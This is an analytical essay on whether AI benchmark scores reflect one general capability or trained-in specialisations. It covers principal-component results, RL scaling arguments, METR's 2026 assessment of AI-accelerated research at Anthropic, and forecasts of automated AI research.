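Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index, as it stood soon after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. The twelve benchmarks with the largest weights on it covered science questions, programming, mathematics and games, and their weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30.

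The second component was much smaller, and only borderline significant when compared with components from random data. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company (office work) | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse (computer use) | +0.37 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment (building factories in a game) | +0.33 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | −0.35 |
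| VPCT (visual reasoning) | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | −0.26 |

A model that scores high on this component is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than expected from its general level. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI takes as a possible sign of the limits of generalisation.

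Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still did better on software than their general index predicts, but that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had come within a point of that index in mathematics. More training on mathematics would explain the change in mathematics, though Epoch AI does not identify a cause.

Correlations between pairs of benchmarks also suggest a strong general component. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the models they share and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The notes on method swap these two figures, presumably by mistake.) The gap would probably be larger if skills mostly stayed within their own field. But some pairs of benchmarks may share only five models,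 and those models can be released years apart.

### Release dates and model size

If models A to D in the example came out one year apart, both benchmarks would have a trend of 20 points a year. Subtracting that trend leaves +5, −5, −5 and +5 in mathematics, and −5, +5, +5 and −5 in office tasks. The correlation falls from 0.90 to −1. The first component came entirely from the trend over time, and models that were above the trend in mathematics were below it in office tasks.

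Real scores don't behave like this. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks remained positively correlated.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) made a similar adjustment for 96 model configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks. It used factor analysis, which is related to PCA but counts only the variance that benchmarks have in common. The largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Neither analysis found a significant second dimension after the adjustment.

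The improvement in models over time therefore doesn't fully explain the general component. But models of the same date also differ in size and in how much their developers spent on them. Kearns (2025) studied open models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and found that the dominant factor appeared to be largely a proxy for model size. A larger model learns more of nearly everything in pre-training. This is a kind of generality, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves anything else.

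### Whether reasoning models weakened the general component

Krakauer argues that models have become more specialised. He analysed three successive groups of models on four benchmarks, two of grade-school and competition mathematics, one of programming and one of general knowledge:

| Release period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
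| From September 2024, when reasoning models arrived | 4 | 64% |

The last row is almost no evidence that abilities rise together less as developers start to train for reasoning, although the pattern looks like that. With only four models, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were completely unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test. Some of the benchmarks were also close to saturation, which leaves little real difference between the best models to measure.

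The fall between the first two periods is better supported, because it also appears on five benchmarks, where the figure drops from 92% to 77%. But it happened before reasoning models arrived, and it is based on seven models in each period.

In 2026, an outside team posted a version of the ECI with four axes instead of one. The team included groups of people as test-takers, who don't fit on a single scale with models. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, whereas many models show the opposite pattern. The four axes roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests.

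This version predicted held-back scores better than a single axis did, but the team had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated fits produced different axes until the team added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new models tend to improve on their predecessors. Four axes describe the data reasonably well, but which four depends partly on those assumptions.

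### Why correlation does not prove transfer

A developer could have separate teams for mathematics, programming and office work, each building its own training data and adding ten points to its own benchmark with every release. The three scores would be perfectly correlated even if nothing the model learned from one team's data helped it with another team's tasks.

In what Epoch AI calls the "contingent" world, every ability needs its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. In the "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves performance on everything, including tasks that look unrelated. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. AI has resembled each at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early language models learned to predict text and overtook specialised systems on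 many language tasks.

Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, and heavy spending on specialised training environments as somewhat stronger evidence. But the spending is ambiguous too, because each environment would be worth more to a developer if training in it also improved a model elsewhere.

Correlation also doesn't measure how large the gains are. If three successive models score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 2, 3 and 4 in experimental design, the correlation is 1, although the models have hardly improved at designing experiments. Scores can therefore be highly correlated even when models make very little progress on work that developers find hard to train for.

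Developers know which benchmarks people watch. Epoch AI warns that they can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate some models. It also reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

### Comparisons that could separate the two worlds

One useful comparison is between models of the same date and size but with different training. In the deep world, a model trained hard on programming would also gain in mathematics and vision, while in the contingent world it would pull ahead only in programming. The cleanest comparison varies only the reinforcement learning. Experiments on small open models have done this, but frontier developers have not published such a comparison. Outsiders can compare Claude with its contemporaries, but they don't know the models' sizes or what else differed in their training.

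Another approach uses benchmarks that nobody trains for. If the general component is deep, scores on them should rise about as much as scores on popular benchmarks of similar difficulty. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two early results. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, although developers seem unlikely to have trained on it. On MirrorCode, the test of rebuilding programs, models also do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones.

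These results are hard to explain if every gain needs its own training data. But they show fairly near transfer, because a puzzle from an obscure game may need the same kind of search as a chess puzzle, and most programming skill applies in any language. Epoch AI considers it possible that models now improve at everything at once, but says it is less clear how well they generalise to tasks further from their training, including tasks that are hard to check.

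Suitable benchmarks are hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, a researcher who looked only at well-known benchmarks of unusual tasks would underestimate transfer.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Component analysis can find only abilities that the benchmarks measure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. Ten written exams would probably produce a strong general component among people too, but we would learn little from them about who could run a restaurant.

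Most benchmarks consist of narrow tasks such as fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems and writing reports. Epoch AI describes the classic benchmark format as text-only, short and easy to grade. It thinks visual and spatial reasoning lags behind reasoning about text. Its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appeared. The usual tests include few tasks that need such skills, although they make up a large part of ordinary work.

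A benchmark can cover much less than its name suggests. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* points out that GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in three sciences, although developers present scores on it as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. A high score doesn't show that a model could write a research paper.

Newer benchmarks try to represent paid work, and so far they have not revealed a clearly separate ability. Zhu's twelve benchmarks included four of this kind, covering professional tasks, work at a command line and customer service, but these four formed no significant factor of their own. On average, the mean of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in scores on each of the four, though those other scores included the other three paid-work benchmarks. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the improvement depended on the statistical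 method. These benchmarks are also still limited to tasks with a defined result that someone can score.

Epoch AI expects more tests of whole jobs, and its favourite example is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Such tests may be repeated case studies rather than benchmarks. They would cover more of what people do, but a handful would give too few scores to show whether models that are better at mathematics are also better at running a café.

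## What the evidence does to forecasts

Many forecasts of AI extend a trend, such as METR's time horizon or an index of benchmark scores. How far a trend is worth extending depends on what produced it. If growth came from a one-time increase in reinforcement learning (RL), it should slow when developers can no longer increase RL faster than the rest of their computing. If it came from separate training for each kind of work, it should continue where that training is easy to build and lag elsewhere. Forecasters argued about these possibilities in 2025, and results from 2026 partly test their arguments.

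### A boost that could happen only once

In May 2025, Epoch AI examined how long developers could keep increasing the computing power they used for reasoning training, by which it meant mainly reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI had released o3 about four months after o1 and had used ten times as much computing power for its reasoning training.

Such fast growth was possible because RL had started small. Epoch AI estimated that the RL for DeepSeek's R1, which scored similarly to o1, took about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pre-training its base model. The largest training runs of any kind used more than 10^26 operations. Scores in mathematics and code seemed to rise by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in computing.

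If RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months from R1's level, it would match the compute of the largest training runs in about 11 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as those runs, whose compute was growing about fourfold a year. RL compute's yearly growth would therefore drop from a thousandfold, or three tenfold increases, to 0.6 of a tenfold increase. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount to a model's scores, the yearly gain from scaling RL would fall by four-fifths.

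Epoch AI cautioned that R1 might be a poor guide to OpenAI's models, and that a shortage of suitable problems could stop the growth even earlier. But better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress, in which case a limit on computing would matter less. Epoch AI was also highly uncertain how well reasoning training would generalise beyond mathematics and code.

On this argument, progress should have slowed in 2026, but it did not, at least on checkable tasks. METR's horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months in November, and Epoch AI had found acceleration on three of its four measures in April. The argument could still be right about RL. Outsiders don't know how much computing frontier developers use for RL, so it may have reached its limit on schedule while other improvements took over.

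Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a slowdown for similar reasons. He thought 2025 had benefited from easy gains in RL and from higher spending on running models for each task, relative to the cost of a person doing it. By April 2026, he still gave these factors some weight but expected progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025.

### Better environments

Others had predicted that models would improve much faster once developers had good RL environments. They argued that developers had scaled up RL with crude environments because good ones were hard to obtain quickly.

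Greenblatt disagreed in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He thought better environments had already produced a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, so developers would need still better ones just to maintain the pace. He saw a steady trend in AI as the sum of many hard-won advances, several of which look like breakthroughs to the people who make them. He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that had broken the trend: deep learning at large scale and, less certainly, the scaling-up of generative pre-training. At a rate of one every ten years, the chance of at least one more in a three-year period is about 26%.

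He also considered whether developers had only recently started to take environments seriously. If so, they would move people and money from other work that was nearly as useful, so the net gain would be modest. He also found it hard to imagine that fixing botched training runs would be worth more than a fourfold increase in effective compute, or about half a year of progress.

Greenblatt also considered whether models would soon build good environments for themselves. He expected them to give people increasing help with this work long before they could do it alone, so he saw no reason to expect a sudden change. He guessed that engineers take a few days to build a good new class of environment, so a model would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to do the job. He expected models to reach that in about three years.

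Progress has since been faster than he expected. In 2025 he predicted, by simple extrapolation, that models would complete half of checkable month-long tasks in three years. GPT-6 Astra reached a working week in 2026, and a working month is about two doublings longer, which would take a little over seven months at METR's latest rate. Astra's 80% horizon is probably seven to ten hours, so models would reach 24 hours at that success rate in five or six months. If growth continues, models will pass both marks in 2027, about a year earlier than he predicted.

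This doesn't show that better environments caused the faster progress. When Greenblatt revised his forecasts in an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, he gave other reasons. Several new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had exceeded his expectations, agents had completed very large software projects, and he expected a big increase in training compute in 2026, probably mostly for pre-training. He also thought better scaffolds could help more with very large tasks than he had realised.

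Models started building environments early, as DeepSeek's 1,827 synthetic environments show, but OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of such jobs in October 2026. The help models provide seems to be increasing gradually rather than suddenly.

### General skill from many environments

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, argued in 2025 that training on enough varied environments would give models general skills. Pre-training is a precedent, because models that learned to predict all kinds of text became useful for tasks they weren't specifically trained to do. The argument assumes that many kinds of work require some of the same skills, that RL will teach those skills rather than tricks specific to each environment, and that developers can build sufficiently varied environments.

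The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, instead see developers' need to train skills one by one as a sign that models generalise weakly. A new office worker can learn an unfamiliar expenses program in an afternoon without first practising on hundreds of copies of similar programs.

The main question is whether each new skill takes less training than the one before. Suppose a model's first environment takes 1,000 practice tasks to master, and this number falls by 20% whenever the number of environments doubles. After 32 environments, a new one would still take about 330 tasks. After 1,000, it would take a little over 100, and after a million, only about 12. If skills don't carry over, every environment takes 1,000 tasks however many came before. Developers would buy a lot of environments in both cases, so we can't tell from their purchases alone whether skills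 carry over.

Experiments that trained agents in one environment and tested them in others don't settle Mechanize's argument either, though some found transfer. To test it, researchers would have to train similar models on ten, 100 and 1,000 environments and measure how much practice each model then needed in a new one.

Greenblatt's account falls between these views. He thinks models have poor taste and judgement in many fields, and that these improve much more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. He suggests that judgement in a field comes mostly from pre-training or from RL in that field, and at present carries over poorly to others. Pre-training progresses perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall, so judgement would improve at roughly that slower rate in fields without much RL. He presents this as one possible explanation, and thought unusually fast progress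 in pre-training might soon weaken the pattern.

If he is right, Mechanize's argument could hold for working habits such as checking results and recovering from mistakes, and Patel's and Sutskever's for judgement. A model might then work out how to use an unfamiliar accounting program but not notice that a company's figures look suspicious.

### Training for whatever is valuable

Weak transfer might not limit AI much if developers can train directly for every kind of work customers will pay for. They would need to divide that work into kinds, grade attempts at each, and spend less on the training than it earns them.

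Developers can probably afford to build training environments for many occupations. Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI might spend around $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic around $6 billion. He thought they could reasonably spend a twentieth of such a budget on environments, which could easily come to $1 billion. That would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, or 100 for each of 1,000 occupations. He also estimated that the computing to train a model on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, so it can make sense to spend a similar amount on creating the task.

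Grading is a bigger problem because developers can't buy a cheap and reliable test of whether a business plan is wise. More money helps much less with such tests than with copying websites or spreadsheet programs.

Direct training can therefore support growth that is fast but uneven across kinds of work. Developers would start with work that is valuable and easy to grade, and other work would begin to improve later. Computer use has roughly followed this path, starting later than software but improving about as fast. A forecaster who expects most progress to come from direct training should consider when developers will start on each kind of work and how well they can grade it, rather than apply one date to everything.

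### How quickly a gap can grow

A large gap between two abilities can mean a short delay or a very long one, depending on how fast each improves. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) expresses confidence that models face a "messiness tax" when they move from benchmarks to real work, but not that the tax slows the growth of their abilities.

Suppose that a model's horizon is 40 hours on checkable software tasks and one hour on some other kind of work. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the delay is

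3.6 × log₂(40) ≈ 19 months

If the slower ability doubles half as often, every 7.2 months, the gap itself grows. After t months, it is

40 × 2^(t/3.6 − t/7.2) = 40 × 2^(t/7.2)

| | Software horizon, hours | Other work at equal growth, hours | Other work doubling half as often, hours | Gap in the slower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 1 | 1 | 40 times |
| After 12 months | 403 | 10 | 3.2 | 127 times |
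| After 24 months | 4,064 | 102 | 10 | 403 times |

In the slower case, the other ability takes 38 months instead of 19 to reach 40 hours, a working week. Just before then, if the software trend lasted, models could be doing years of checkable work but still be unable to finish a week of the other kind. Slower growth therefore delays the automation of that work but doesn't prevent it.

The two cases are also hard to tell apart at first. In four months, the gap in the slower case grows only from 40 to 59 times, or by 47%. That is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon, whose confidence interval ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it. A record as short as Naam's from OpenAI could therefore be used to detect only a much larger difference in growth.

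Estimates of the gap's current size differ widely. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that the gap was not growing rapidly. Naam later estimated a 33-fold gap for OpenAI, using an 80% success rate. If both measured the same gap correctly, it grew more than tenfold in about seven months, whereas in the slower case above it would only about double in that time. Much of the difference probably comes from how they measured the gap, so the two figures are a poor basis for a trend.

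### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI could also improve at work that it isn't directly trained on and that transfer doesn't help with. A model that is good at programming can speed up AI research, which can improve pre-training or make training environments cheaper to build. Its programming skill would then help the next model at other kinds of work, even if it didn't make the current model better at them.

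On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much this was happening at Anthropic. METR staff had worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw internal benchmark scores, computing data, code statistics and surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

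METR estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR called this number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, the extra growth is 0.9 times the old rate, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of that 0.9. Without AI's contribution, the index would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. AI's share would therefore have grown during the year, as expected if each new model helped more than the last.

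Employees reported much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, those using the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

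In July, METR's Thomas Kwa had used data on Anthropic's code to estimate how much coding agents increase individual researchers' output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output should rise by less. If, for example, output were the square root of the product of code and other work, eight times the code with the same amount of other work would give 2.8 times the output. In every model of this relationship that Kwa (2026) tried, coding agents alone more than doubled output. But he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

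A doubling of overall progress is much more than some forecasters expected. The blogger thezvi writes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Greenblatt reasoned that most AI research is either expensive to check or needs taste, so companies that coded faster would soon be held up by something else. He thought models could help most with optimised versions of precisely specified experiments, internal tools, and cheap experiments with prompts and scaffolds. But he also noted that much progress comes from fairly routine research, where a very fast engineer with mediocre taste would help a lot. METR's result suggests this kind of help may already matter more than he expected.

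### Doubts about the acceleration

The published scores allow other explanations. During the year, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger type of model than Opus, and a larger model can score higher without any change in the pace of research. thezvi points out that public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement. But scores kept rising quickly after the jump in three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, which makes that explanation harder to believe.

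It is still possible that there was both a jump and faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the data quite well. An increase of 1.63 times would still be a real acceleration, though smaller than 1.9 times, and it falls within METR's confidence interval.

METR's time horizons don't clearly show the acceleration in the Anthropic report. Greenblatt put the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, and METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. METR's horizons cover several companies and may not include Anthropic's unreleased models, so both results can be correct. But doubling the growth rate of every capability trend because of that report would go well beyond the evidence.

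METR lists several reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. The AECI also concentrates on checkable tasks, and METR was less certain how far the acceleration extended to broader, less well-specified work.

That last caveat matters most for generalisation. Faster research could improve judgement along with everything else, but it could also help Anthropic build more automatically graded environments, which would mainly raise scores on the tasks in the index. In the second case, AI's help with research would widen the gap between abilities that can be graded automatically and those that can't.

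METR might also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. As AI takes over more research tasks, progress could accelerate again. METR saw no strong evidence that algorithms, computing or data would be a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

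Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. The missing details might have shown how much of the gain came from RL and in which fields, which outsiders would need to know to estimate transfer.

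The estimate also matters for Anthropic's own safety policy. The company had defined a threshold at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and said in August that it had not reached that point. METR later found that the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised the company would publish its own analysis.

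### Forecasts of automated AI research

In his April post, Greenblatt almost doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. By full automation, he means that dismissing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. He gave that about 26% and a slightly weaker milestone, parity, about 30%. A company reaches parity in a field when it would lose less by dismissing all its staff in that field than by going back to AI from 2020. People may still contribute a lot at parity.

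He compared his median dates with Cotra's:

| Milestone | Greenblatt | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | early 2031 | early 2030 |
| Parity in the work needed to produce and improve AI, including manufacturing, construction and mining | late 2034 | mid-2032 |

The comparison in the second row is inexact because Greenblatt's milestone also includes the ability to win wars. Both forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic, and Greenblatt warned that his numbers were unstable.

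The gap between a forecaster's median dates for two milestones overstates how long they expect the second to take once AI reaches the first. Greenblatt's median date for AI that outperforms top human experts is about 3.5 years after his median date for parity in AI research. But if parity arrives before 2035, his median for the remaining step is only about 1.75 years. The gap between the dates is larger because long delays are possible at every stage, and they add up.

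For example, suppose that the wait for one milestone and the further wait for the next are independent, and that each is equally likely to last one, two or 12 years. Each wait has a median of two years, but the median of their total is 13 years, because at least one wait lasts 12 years in five of the nine combinations. The median dates for the two milestones are therefore 11 years apart, although the median delay between them is only two years.

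Some forecasts based on Anthropic's data are much earlier. Thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the company's figures on how much research its models lead. If that trend continued, Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. By Thezvi's own naive extrapolation from METR's report, AI that improves itself without human help may be less than a year away.

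These extrapolations assume that AI will take over the remaining parts of research as smoothly as the earlier ones. Most of the acceleration so far has come from AI assisting people, and McCandlish summarises METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If models first took over work that was easy to specify and check, the remaining work would depend more on judgement, where the evidence for transfer is weakest. But a company may be able to go much faster without AI that has excellent judgement, because a few people with good research taste can direct many agents.

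Whether a forecast appears on track also depends on the measure. Thezvi compares the speed of AI research and considers METR's findings several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam considers the scenario far too optimistic about AI at work, based on the length of real tasks that agents complete reliably. AI could be ahead of the scenario on research speed and behind it on task length, especially if people supply the judgement that agents lack.
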